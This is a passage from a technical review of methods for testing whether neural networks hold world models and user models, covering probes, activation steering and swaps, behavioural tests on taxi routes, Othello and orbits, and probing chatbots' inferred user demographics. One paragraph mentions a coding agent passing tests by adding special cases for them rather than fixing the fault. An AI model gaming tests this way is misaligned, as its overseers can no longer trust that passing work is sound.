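After 1,000 steps, even a push toward the right answer does almost nothing, so a failed push toward the probe's answer wouldn't show that the probe had misread the pairing. After 8,000 steps, the push toward the right answer usually works. The two pushes are identical when the probe is right, so the difference of 183 corrections between them must come from questions where the probe was wrong. Counting only corrections would miss that a similar intervention at this stage lowered accuracy over all questions from 25.5% to 23.8%, because it spoiled more right answers than it corrected wrong ones.

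When a probe finds the right pairing but the model answers wrongly, the information may still have reached the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example. Suppose a network always gives the first of two possible answers a score of 0. It gives the second a score of −1 when that answer is right and −2 when it is wrong. The network always chooses the first answer, and a probe can be right every time the network is wrong. But the second score also depends on which answer is right, so the information did reach the output.

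At the end of Pythia-1.4B's training, a decoder that read the final activations did no better on 193 wrong answers than one that read only the scores of the possible answers. The test was small, but it found no sign that information was lost between the final activations and the scores. Even if pushing the activations in some direction changes the output as expected, that doesn't show that the unaltered model uses the same direction.

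### Steering where decoders find nothing

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 12 tasks on each of six models (72 cases), looking for facts that a decoder could read but steering couldn't affect. Only three cases fitted this expected pattern. The main decoder was the *logit lens*, which applies the model's own final step to an earlier layer to see which words it would produce. In ten cases (14 by another table in the paper), function vectors steered the model but the logit lens couldn't find the answer. Adjusting the lens for differences between layers helped little. A small nonlinear probe found the answer in five of the ten cases, but all three decoders failed in the other five.

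These five cases are weaker evidence than they seem. The decoders looked for the answer in unsteered activations, but a function vector supplies a task, and the model may work out the answer only after the vector is added. In one Mistral model, the logit lens found an object's colour 1.2% of the time before steering and 91.8% after it. In Llama and Gemma models, it often found little even after steering. The scoring may explain some of this, because a steered answer counted if it appeared anywhere in a short continuation, while the lens had to find it as the next token.

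Three of the five cases also involved naming colours. There are so few common colours that a control probe trained on shuffled answers had the right one among its top ten guesses at least 88% of the time, which left a real probe little room to do better. To show that a model uses something no decoder can read, a tester should try to decode the same thing that the intervention changes, which for a function vector is the task.

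### Swap the states of two inputs

*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) notes that steering results alone don't distinguish a fixed task direction from a state that depends on the input. A swap helps tell them apart because it takes the new state from another real input.

Suppose one prompt contains examples of antonyms and ends with "hot", and another contains examples of translation into Spanish and ends with "dog". The tester copies the supposed task state from the second prompt into the first.

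- If the answer is "caliente", the state carried the task.
- If it is "perro", the state carried the second prompt's answer.
- If it is still "cold", the swap had no effect.

The tester should choose pairs like this one, where the predicted answer differs from both original answers. Otherwise, copying all of a late layer's activations at the last word would pass the test just by transferring the second prompt's answer.

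The score is the share of pairs that give the predicted answer. A high score on new pairs shows that the copied state is enough to change the task in those prompts. It doesn't show that the model needs this state, since the model may also store the task elsewhere. To check, the tester can take prompts that do have examples and replace the state with its average over many tasks. If the model still performs the task, it has another way to represent the task.

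### The subspace illusion

Testers often swap activations along only one direction, which they find by searching for swaps that change the output as expected. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that such a swap can succeed through a path that the network doesn't normally use.

To see how, add an activation *c* to the toy network. *c* is 0 for every user, and the network writes long sentences if *b* + 2*c* is 1 and short ones if it is 0. As before, *a* and *b* are both 1 for a trained user and 0 for an untrained one, and *a* has no effect. The tester swaps the component along *v* = (1, 0, 1)/√2, the direction that combines *a* and *c* equally. This component is 1/√2 for the trained user and 0 for the untrained user. Replacing the trained user's value with the untrained user's subtracts ½ from both *a* and *c*.

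| | a | b | c | b + 2c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained user | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Untrained user | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained user after the swap | ½ | 1 | −½ | 0 |

The sentences become short, as predicted, but *b*, which controls sentence length for real users, hasn't changed. The swap worked because it combined *a*, which varies with the user but doesn't affect the output, with *c*, which affects the output but doesn't vary. This turned a difference in *a* into a change in *c*.

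The tester can detect this by swapping each part separately. Swapping *a* alone changes nothing. Swapping *c* alone also changes nothing, because *c* is 0 for both users. Swapping *b* alone makes the sentences short. Makelov and colleagues reported the same effect in real language models.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They showed that even intuitive, desirable explanations can meet it, so explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept can fail the check. They also argued that the real examples resulted from how the researchers had trained and evaluated the swaps. Their reply is a good reason not to treat a failed check as proof that a direction is meaningless. The check still helps someone who wants to know what the unaltered network does, as the toy example shows.

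The tester can also compare the altered activations with ordinary ones. Separating *a* from *b* requires an unusual combination, because *b* must be set to 0 while *a* stays at 1. But each of those values occurs for some real user, whereas *c* is never −½.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

A network might store a variable in a more complicated form than a direction, so a tester may want to search with nonlinear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, arbitrarily complex maps can align any network with any algorithm. In one experiment, they used a language model with random weights, which couldn't work out who receives something in a sentence. With their maps, the results of swapping the model's internal states still matched the proposed algorithm 100% of the time.

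Even an untrained network's activations generally identify the input, so a sufficiently flexible map can compute the algorithm's variable itself. When the tester changes that variable, the map can produce whatever activations make the later layers give the required output. A match between the network and the algorithm is then weak evidence of how the network works. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg limit the maps in their definition to simple functions for a similar reason.

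Several restrictions make the test informative again:

- Fix the type of map before the search, starting with linear maps. This assumes something about how the network stores information, so the tester should state the assumption and report results for each type tried.
- Run the same search on an untrained copy of the network, and on the trained network with a deliberately wrong algorithm.
- Test the map on new words and sentence patterns, so that it can't succeed by memorising the pairs used to fit it.

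Suppose a task has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. A linear map scores 92% on the trained network and 52% on the untrained one, while a flexible map scores 99% on both. With these invented scores, the linear result is more convincing despite its lower accuracy, because the flexible map does just as well on a network that has learned nothing.

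## Test for a world model from behaviour alone

A tester who can't read a network's activations can still check whether the network responds similarly to similar situations and differently to different ones.

### Why next-step accuracy is a weak test

The usual behavioural test gives a network part of a sequence, such as the first moves of a game, and checks whether its top prediction for the next step is legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues prove in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that a network that correctly separates legal from illegal next steps after every possible history has recovered the rules completely. But a network can score almost perfectly without having recovered anything close to the rules.

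Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. The players fill the whole board, and a move is legal if its column isn't full. The state is the number of discs in each column. A program that ignores the game and picks a column at random can make an illegal move only when a column is full, and fewer than 1% of states have a full column. The program therefore passes the test without any information about the board.

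Two states can allow the same next step and differ only much later. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about systems with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them, guarantees that for any two distinct states, some sequence of further steps is legal from one and illegal from the other. A tester has to look at sequences long enough to include that difference.

### Compression and distinction on a small map

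Suppose a town's junctions form a three-by-three grid, and its one-way streets run only east (E) or south (S). Every trip starts at the north-west corner, so a driver can go east at most twice and south at most twice.

The histories ES and SE both end at the central junction, so a system with an accurate model of the map should allow the same continuations after both. Vafa and colleagues call this *compression*.

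The histories E and S end at different junctions, and a system that knows the map should tell them apart, a requirement called *distinction*. The next-step test can't separate them because both junctions allow either E or S next. But a driver who went east can still go south twice, while one who went south can do so only once. The shortest continuations that are legal after E but not after S are SS, ESS and SES, which form the *boundary* between the two states.

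The system has a boundary of its own, made up of the shortest continuations that it allows after the first history and rejects after the second. Comparing the two boundaries gives two scores:

- *Distinction recall* is the share of the true boundary that the system allows after the first history and rejects after the second.
- *Distinction precision* is the share of the system's own boundary that really is legal after the first history and illegal after the second.

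Suppose a system makes no mistakes after E but two after S. After S, it allows the continuation ESS, which runs off the map, and rejects the continuation SE, which is legal. Because it rejects SE, it also rejects SES. It therefore separates the two histories on SS and SES but not on ESS, so its recall is 2/3. Its own boundary is SS and SE, of which only SS is correct, so its precision is 1/2.

For compression, the true boundary is empty. A pair of histories scores 1 if the system's boundary is empty too, and 0 if the system allows even one continuation after the first history that it rejects after the second. A system that always answered "east or south" would score perfectly on compression and zero on distinction recall, so a tester needs both measures.

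Real networks give almost every step some probability, so the tester also has to choose a threshold. Vafa and colleagues count a step as allowed if its probability is above 1%.

1. Pick a state at random, and two histories that lead to it.
2. Have the network generate 30 continuations from the first history, using only steps it allows.
3. Check whether it also allows every step of those continuations after the second history. One rejected step means a compression score of 0.
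4. Pick two different states and a history for each. List the true boundary up to a fixed length (five steps in their road experiment), and estimate the network's boundary from 30 generated continuations.
5. Average over many states and pairs, and run the same test on an untrained network.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to networks trained on routes between the pickup and drop-off points of New York taxi rides. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the networks saw only sequences of an origin, a destination and directions such as N or SW. One network trained on shortest paths, another on shortest paths computed after the researchers had randomly altered the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

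For new pairs of origin and destination, between 96% and 99% of the routes were valid. The first network found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

| Training routes | Legal next step | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
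| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first two networks scored low partly because their training routes never wandered, whereas the test histories were random walks. A network that has learned which turns are sensible may also give a very low probability to turns that are legal but pointless.

That objection doesn't apply to the network trained on random walks, whose distinction scores are nearly perfect. Its compression score is only 0.50, but the scoring is strict. If the 30 continuations averaged 25 steps, the network would have to pass 750 checks in a row. One failure per thousand steps would reduce its score to 0.47.

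The scores also depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.01%, the same network scored 0.79 for compression, 1.00 for distinction precision and 0.97 for distinction recall. At 0.0001%, compression rose to 0.99 but distinction recall fell to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues conclude that every network is incoherent at every threshold, which seems too strong for the random-walk network at 0.01%. Testers should report results for several thresholds.

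The researchers also drew the map implied by each network's routes. They generated 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections and kept the real intersections in place. Their algorithm added a false street only when a route contained an impossible turn. The random-walk network's map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. About 20% of that network's routes were invalid. As a control, the researchers added random errors to the same share of correct routes. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors don't explain the false streets.

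To see whether this affected navigation, they created detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

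A driver with a map can replan from any junction, but the first two networks mostly couldn't. The third had an advantage because it was trained on random walks, which already resemble routes full of detours.

The two versions of Othello-GPT also differ on these measures. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, with a distinction precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.27. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, 97% of the random-game network's games remained legal, compared with 5% of the championship network's. These results agree with those from the nonlinear probes, which decoded the board much more accurately from the network trained on random games.

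When a chatbot's probabilities aren't available, the tester can ask it directly whether a continuation is allowed. Vafa and colleagues gave language models statements about how three people were seated in three seats. Two sets of statements could leave the same seating arrangements possible, and the model had to judge whether a further statement was consistent with each set. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the statements fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression score was only 0.21. The researchers asked about five further statements per state, and one inconsistency meant failure. If inconsistencies were independent, a score of 0.21 would correspond to agreement on about 73% of individual statements. The highest reported score was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, although the researchers write in the text that no model exceeded 40%.

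### Teach the system something new

A system with a world model should be able to use it on a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests this by fine-tuning a network on very little data and examining how it fills in the rest. A learner's tendency to fill gaps in one way rather than another is its *inductive bias*, so the paper calls the test an *inductive bias probe*. Unlike the probes used on activations, it uses only the network's predictions, but the tester needs permission to train the network further.

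When the world has a finite number of states, the procedure is:

1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1. Two inputs that lead to the same state always get the same label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled inputs.
3. Record its predictions for inputs that weren't in that training set.
4. Start again from the original network with new labels, 100 times in all.

The labels mean nothing, and the small training set may omit some states, so accuracy isn't the point. The tester checks whether the predictions follow the states. If m(x) is the fine-tuned network's prediction for input x, the two scores are:

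R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ lead to the same state )

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ lead to different states )

R-IB measures whether the network *respects* state, and D-IB whether it *distinguishes* states.

Suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a line and moves right (R) or left (L). The histories R and RRL both lead to position 2, while RR and RRRL both lead to position 3. One learner generalises by position. Another looks only at the last move, because the histories in its training set that led to position 2 all happened to end in R and those that led to position 3 all ended in L. Their predictions for the four histories, in the order R, RRL, RR, RRRL, are:

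| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | Learner that uses position | Learner that uses last move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Each row has two same-state pairs, for a total of eight. The learner that uses position agrees on all eight, so its R-IB is 1. The learner that uses the last move agrees on four, so its R-IB is 0.5. The first learner agrees on eight of the 16 different-state pairs, for a D-IB of 0.5, and the second agrees on 12, for a D-IB of 0.25. A learner that always predicted 0 would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.

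Even the perfect learner gets only 0.5 for D-IB, because two random labels match half the time. The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues applied the idea to planetary orbits. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also answers other questions:

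F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The researchers trained a network to predict positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets, each labelled with a simple function of the Newtonian state, meaning the planet's mass, relative position and relative velocity. They compared it with an *oracle*, a learner that receives the true state directly. The fine-tuned network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

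Next, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force. A program searched for a formula linking these predictions to the true masses and distances. It found a different formula in each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five didn't include distance. When the researchers ran the same search on the oracle's predictions, it recovered Newton's law every time, so neither the training data nor the search program explains the failure.

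According to Vafa and colleagues, the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas are weaker evidence for this claim than for the failure itself, because a search program has to return some formula even if the predictions are mostly noise, and would probably return a different one for each noisy sample.

The network's design may also be responsible. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate codes. Each code was represented by numbers that started out random, so the network had to learn from data which codes stood for neighbouring places. In the released network, a linear probe on these numbers recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters, which is a poor basis for calculating distance. Later layers may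 recover finer detail, since the network predicts positions so well.

In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues found that the shortfall (1 − R²) was roughly proportional to V^1.33 / D^1.15, where V is the number of codes and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of codes made the shortfall about 2.5 times as large, and offsetting this took more than twice as much data.

They then gave networks continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. Networks that saw a long stretch of the orbit learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. Networks that saw only the last few positions developed representations of Newtonian forces. The original test showed correctly that the network hadn't learned Newton's law, but this result doesn't hold for every network that predicts sequences. A network can also fail a test for one world model because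 it has learned another.

Vafa and colleagues also tried a small version on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the force given for ten of them, and had to predict the other forces. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most predictions were poor. The task is solvable, because the masses within one solar system don't change, so the force is a constant divided by the square of the planet's distance from its sun. But a model that can use this law correctly elsewhere could still fail to identify that it applies here.

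### Lattices and Othello

Vafa and colleagues ran the finite version of the test on Othello and on a lattice, which is the line of positions from the example with an extra option to stay put. The table shows two of the five network designs they tried. The transformer is the standard network behind chatbots, and the LSTM is an older design that updates a memory at each step. "Untrained" networks started the small labelling tasks from random weights.

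| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The trained networks' top predictions were always legal on this five-position lattice and were legal at least 99.6% of the time in Othello. But learning Othello didn't improve either of the transformer's scores.

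The Othello inputs were all openings that used the same ten moves in different orders. This prevented a network from scoring well just by comparing which moves two games contained.

The transformer was worse at telling different boards apart when they had the same legal moves (D-IB of 0.458) than when their legal moves differed (0.625). It therefore tended to group boards by what a player could do next, which is what its original training had rewarded.

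These scores don't necessarily contradict the earlier evidence that networks trained on random Othello games represent the full board and use it to predict moves. The scores measure what a network learns from 100 arbitrary labels. A network could compute the board to find legal moves and still learn the new labels from some other feature.

Vafa and colleagues also trained the networks on three new questions about the board, such as which colour had more discs. Earlier training in predicting Othello moves helped every design on all three. The transformer's accuracy on the disc question rose from 75% to 96%.

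They claim that networks with better inductive bias scores did better on these questions, and report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 with accuracy. But these figures omit the sign, and the correlations don't support the claim. Recalculating them from the published scores, using the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB) for all ten trained and untrained networks, gives values of nearly the same size, but all negative. One untrained network with almost random predictions has by far the highest ratio, which explains much of the negative correlation.

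### Pulleys and shallow cues

In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) borrowed a test from research on how people reason about machines. They gave language models pulley systems written as drawing code and asked about *mechanical advantage*, the factor by which a system reduces the force needed to lift a weight.

In the first study, the true value was always between 1 and 5, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The four models scored between 23.1% and 26.1%. Their estimates depended mainly on the number of pulleys, while rope thickness and ceiling height had no detectable effect. Once the researchers controlled for the number of pulleys and other visible features, only GPT-4o's estimates still rose with the true value. Counting pulleys works fairly well as a heuristic because systems with more pulleys usually have a greater mechanical advantage.

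The second study paired a working system with a random jumble of the same parts, which removed the pulley count as a clue. The models picked the working system 80.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best, Claude 3 Opus, scored 92%. However, the working system was on the right in 110 of its 150 trials, so always answering "right" would have scored 73%.

The third study replaced the jumble with a system that looked connected but transferred no force to the weight. Accuracy fell to 55.3% for GPT-4o and 46.3% for Claude 3 Opus, an average of 50.8%. GPT-4o's score was slightly better than chance, so Robertson and Wolff checked whether it did well on the same diagrams after they swapped left and right. It didn't, which suggests it wasn't recognising particular systems.

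The models may therefore have succeeded in the second study by noticing disorder. But the researchers also changed the question between the studies, from which system had the greater mechanical advantage to which needed less force. Asking the same question about both kinds of pair would show how much of the drop came from the diagrams. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The researchers have kept the diagrams off the public internet, which would make a repeat on newer models more informative.

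### When the test is at fault

A system may fail a behavioural test because it has no world model or because the test didn't *elicit* (bring out) the one it has. *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models*, a 2025 workshop paper, argues that nobody should claim a system lacks a robust world model on behavioural evidence alone unless they can explain why their test elicits everything the system can do.

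The objection clearly applies to the test in which language models had to write out hundreds of forces without being told what they were. It may also apply to the pulley tests, since the prompts for the second and third studies didn't say that one system might not work.

Fine-tuning can elicit capabilities that prompting does not. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter et al. (2025) found that only fine-tuning brought out a model's hidden capabilities on a code-writing task, and they recommend using it wherever possible. But fine-tuning also changes the network, so the inductive bias probe measures what the network learns during fine-tuning, which is not necessarily what it had learned before.

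Vafa and colleagues accept this and say their question is about a learner, not a fixed model. They reply that people use these networks as starting points for new tasks, so how a network learns matters in its own right. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) similarly argues that current evaluation focuses too much on what a system has already learned and too little on how efficiently it adapts.

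Varying the amount of fine-tuning is one way to check whether weak elicitation explains a bad score. When Vafa and colleagues raised the number of Othello examples from 10 to 500, the transformer's D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85 but its R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58. If the extra examples had been drawing out a hidden tendency to generalise by board, R-IB should have stayed high. This is some evidence that weak elicitation doesn't explain the bad score, though a different training method might still work better.

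A tester can also include a *positive control*, a fact that the network is known to use. For Othello-GPT, this could be whether one square holds a disc belonging to the player about to move, since editing the network's representation of this fact changes its moves. The tester labels inputs by this fact and fine-tunes as before. If the network doesn't generalise by this fact either, its failure on the full board isn't evidence that it doesn't represent the board.

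### Test agents in their environments

An *agent*, such as a program that shops online or fixes code, acts many times and changes its surroundings. In *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue that an agent should therefore be evaluated within its environment, and that success rates aren't enough because different strategies can succeed equally often. For example, two coding agents might pass all the same tests, one by repairing a general fault and the other by adding special cases for those tests.

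Let M be the success measure and φ the property of interest, such as an agent's strategy. M doesn't *identify* φ if two agents can have the same M and different φ. A behavioural test adds a measurement B, taken from the agents' actions, that differs whenever φ differs. For example, the three taxi networks all scored 100% on next steps but performed differently on detours.

Under this definition, two agents with different φ must get different results on B, but agents can also get different results for reasons unrelated to φ. For instance, an agent might fail after a detour because the route has become too long for it to process, even though its model of the map is correct. The tester therefore needs a control that lengthens the route without a detour.

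Cherep and colleagues recommend changing one feature of a realistic environment at a time to find out which facts an agent responds to. Their system intercepts web pages and alters details such as a product's price or rating before a shopping agent sees them. In their experiment, agents were far more sensitive than people to every detail the researchers changed.

A tester can adapt the ideas of compression and distinction to check whether an agent tracks the right facts, which strong reactions don't show. Suppose a shopping agent has to buy the cheapest printer that will arrive by Friday. In one version of the shop, the tester changes only the page layout and the order of the products, so the right choice stays the same. In another, the page looks almost identical, but the tester has moved the cheapest printer's delivery date to Monday. An agent that tracks price and delivery should keep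 its choice in the first version and change it in the second. An agent that picks the first product marked "sale" may do the opposite, even if both agents bought the right printer in the original shop.

Cherep and colleagues also draw a warning from animal research, where poorly designed experiments have led scientists to underestimate what a species can do. An agent may fail the printer test because it never opened the page with the delivery date. Its record of actions would show this, and the tester could then repeat the trial with the date on the first page.

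## Look for a user model in the activations

Researchers who probed Othello-GPT used a short program to compute the correct content of every square. No program can do the same for a user model, because researchers are trying to read what the chatbot takes the user to be, which may differ from who the user is.

Suppose 100 people talk to a medical chatbot and 50 of them have medical training. The chatbot's internal state represents 30 of those 50 as trained, along with 10 of the untrained people. A probe that read this state perfectly would classify 30 trained and 40 untrained people correctly, so its accuracy would be 70%. Another probe might ignore that state, pick up clues elsewhere in the activations and score 85%. The second probe detects medical training more accurately, but it is worse at predicting how the chatbot will answer.

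### Where the labels come from

The choice of labels decides which of these probes looks better. Researchers have used three sources.

| Labels | What a high score shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that a researcher assigns to synthetic users | The probe recovers the assigned attribute | The conversations may be caricatures |
| Real users' descriptions of themselves | The probe identifies the person | The chatbot may have the person wrong |
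| The network's own answers to questions about the user | The probe predicts those answers | Something else may drive the network's ordinary replies |

None of these labels is the internal state itself, so a tester still needs interventions.

### Synthetic users

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a display that shows people what the chatbot LLaMa2Chat-13B infers about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status as they type. Real conversations labeled with these attributes were scarce, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 synthetic ones. They told the models to make each conversation reflect an attribute of the imaginary user, such as being male.

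As a check on the assigned labels, GPT-4 inferred the users' attributes from the conversations. It agreed with the labels 93% of the time for gender, 95% for socioeconomic status and 88% for age. It couldn't reliably infer a user's education unless the conversation stated it, but the linear probes classified education with 96% accuracy. The probes may have used clues that GPT-4 missed, or learned patterns in how the programs wrote the conversations, such as topics they often used for users with little schooling.

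Chen and colleagues trained two sets of probes. For the *reading probes*, they added an unfinished chatbot message, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and used the activations at its last word. That message prompts the network to infer the attribute, so the probe may detect an inference that the network wouldn't otherwise make. For the *control probes*, they used the activations at the end of the user's own message, just before the network generates its reply.

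To test whether the network used these directions, the researchers wrote 30 questions per attribute whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the activations toward one value and then toward a contrasting one, and GPT-4 judged which answer went with which value, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
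|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading probes: accuracy | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Control probes: accuracy | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Reading probes: steering success | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Control probes: steering success | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The control probes were slightly less accurate than the other probes but steered the chatbot better, succeeding 117 times out of 120 compared with 105. A tester who chose probes by accuracy would pick the ones that are worse at changing the chatbot's behaviour.

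Steering changed some of the chatbot's factual claims as well as its style. At first, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers steered its model of the user toward low socioeconomic status, it claimed that no direct flights existed.

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) object that the synthetic users reveal their attributes mostly through stereotypes introduced by the program that wrote them. A probe trained on such conversations can't separate the effect of a stereotype from that of other evidence about the person.

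#### Real users

Chen and colleagues also had 19 people use the dashboard, and its readings were 78% correct after six turns. This is weak evidence that the probes work on real users. All 19 participants had degrees, at least 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women, so a display fixed at "adult, college-educated, female" would have scored at least 82% on those three attributes. The readings were also right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Both figures are below 78%, so they must cover a different set of readings, presumably including earlier turns. When a reading was wrong, the chatbot's answers could still match it, as one would expect if the probe had found the chatbot's model of the user.

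*What Kind of User Are You?*, a 2025 follow-up by Chen, Wu and colleagues, provides better evidence. It applied probes trained on synthetic conversations to comments by Reddit users who had reported their own gender. Without further training, the probes identified gender with 89.5% accuracy, so they had learned more than the quirks of machine-written dialogue. But the poster doesn't report the share of each gender in the data, which readers would need to calculate the accuracy of guessing, or the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the words. Reddit users of different genders also tend to write about different subjects, so the probes may be detecting subject rather than gender.

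The follow-up also steered several open models on 120 user requests. Changing a model's representation of the user had the same effect on the output as stating the attribute in the conversation. As the researchers gradually raised the represented socioeconomic status, the model suggested more and more expensive items. This graded response is more convincing than a single large change, because a push that merely disrupted the network would be unlikely to raise prices steadily as the push grew. Chen and colleagues call the analysis delicate because the cues to a user's identity are subtle and come with confounds.

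### Names, jobs and other people

A probe for the user's gender might only detect whether a conversation mentions men or women. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) used training data designed to prevent this. In 2,500 prompts, an imaginary user stated their gender, race and wealth and also mentioned someone with different attributes, for example a poor user with a rich neighbour. Another 500 prompts had no demographic information.

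They trained linear probes on four open models and scored the probes by *AUC*, the chance that a probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes on the three largest models scored above 0.98 on every attribute, and those on the smallest scored above 0.92.

The researchers then applied the same probes to prompts with only indirect cues. In Magistral, the gender probe predicted the gender that US census records associate with first names, with an AUC of 0.989. When users mentioned a job, the gender reading rose with the actual share of women in that job, with rank correlations of 0.87 for Qwen, 0.82 for GPT-OSS and 0.79 for Magistral. The wealth reading correlated less strongly with wages, at 0.40, 0.70 and 0.43 respectively.

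These associations probably come from the training text. The training text for OLMo, the smallest model, is public. The share of women among the people it describes in each job correlated at 0.80 with the model's gender readings.

A direction learned from "I'm a woman" also responds to "I'm a nurse", but this doesn't fully show that the direction represents the user. The word "nurse" has female associations wherever it appears, and even simple word counts contain such associations, as they do for geography. The training prompts trained the probes to ignore the neighbour's stated wealth, and the probes also worked on further prompts designed to make the user and a bystander hard to tell apart. But the job prompts were all in the first person. A tester could add a *third-party control* by comparing "I work as a nurse" with "My neighbour works as a nurse". If both move the reading by the same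 amount, the probe is tracking the word, whereas if only the first does, the network has connected the job to the user.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also steered the models along the probes' directions. When they pushed a model hard enough along the race direction, its guess about where the user's parents came from switched between Nigeria and France. This shows that the directions affect explicit guesses about the user. The researchers also found stereotyped career advice, but they didn't steer the models during that test, so the test doesn't show that these directions caused the advice.

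### When stereotypes override what the user said

When a user has stated their gender, the tester has something close to a right answer to compare with the user model, because a good model should retain that information. Neplenbroek and colleagues used this to measure how much stereotypes distort the representation. They built 14,000 conversations from templates to control every word the user wrote. Each conversation began with an introduction, with or without a stated demographic group, followed by six requests for advice about topics such as food and hobbies. The topics were either neutral or stereotypical of some group.

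The researchers trained the probes only on the introductions and included an extra "no information" class. They also checked which gender had the lowest *surprisal*, or −log of the probability the network assigns to a word, after the words "I think the gender of this user is".

When users didn't state their race, stereotypically Asian topics raised the share of "Asian" readings from 7.4% to 98.8% in Gemma 2 and from zero to 24.6% in Llama 3.1.

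The probes were more accurate when users stated their identity, but they still made errors. When the conversation covered topics stereotypically associated with another group, the probes on Llama inferred the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. In several cases on Gemma, including for white and non-binary users, the probe chose the stereotyped group more often (56% to 74% of the time) than the stated one (24% to 39%).

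The same third-party control would help here, since someone can ask about miso soup on behalf of a flatmate. Without it, a probe trained only on short introductions may be responding to the topic of the later messages, while the user's stated identity is still represented elsewhere in the activations.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then steered the networks back toward the stated group. That group then had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of conversations, and in every conversation for many groups. The networks' answers also mentioned the group more often. But with stronger steering, the answers degenerated until they contained only the group's name. The steering direction may therefore partly promote the word itself, which would also lower its surprisal without correcting any user model.

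Steering toward "no information" made the networks mention the stereotyped group even more often in their answers to indirect questions, possibly because the probe learned this class from introductions that lacked a demographic statement. The direction may therefore represent the missing statement rather than uncertainty about the person.

### Remove the cue's direction

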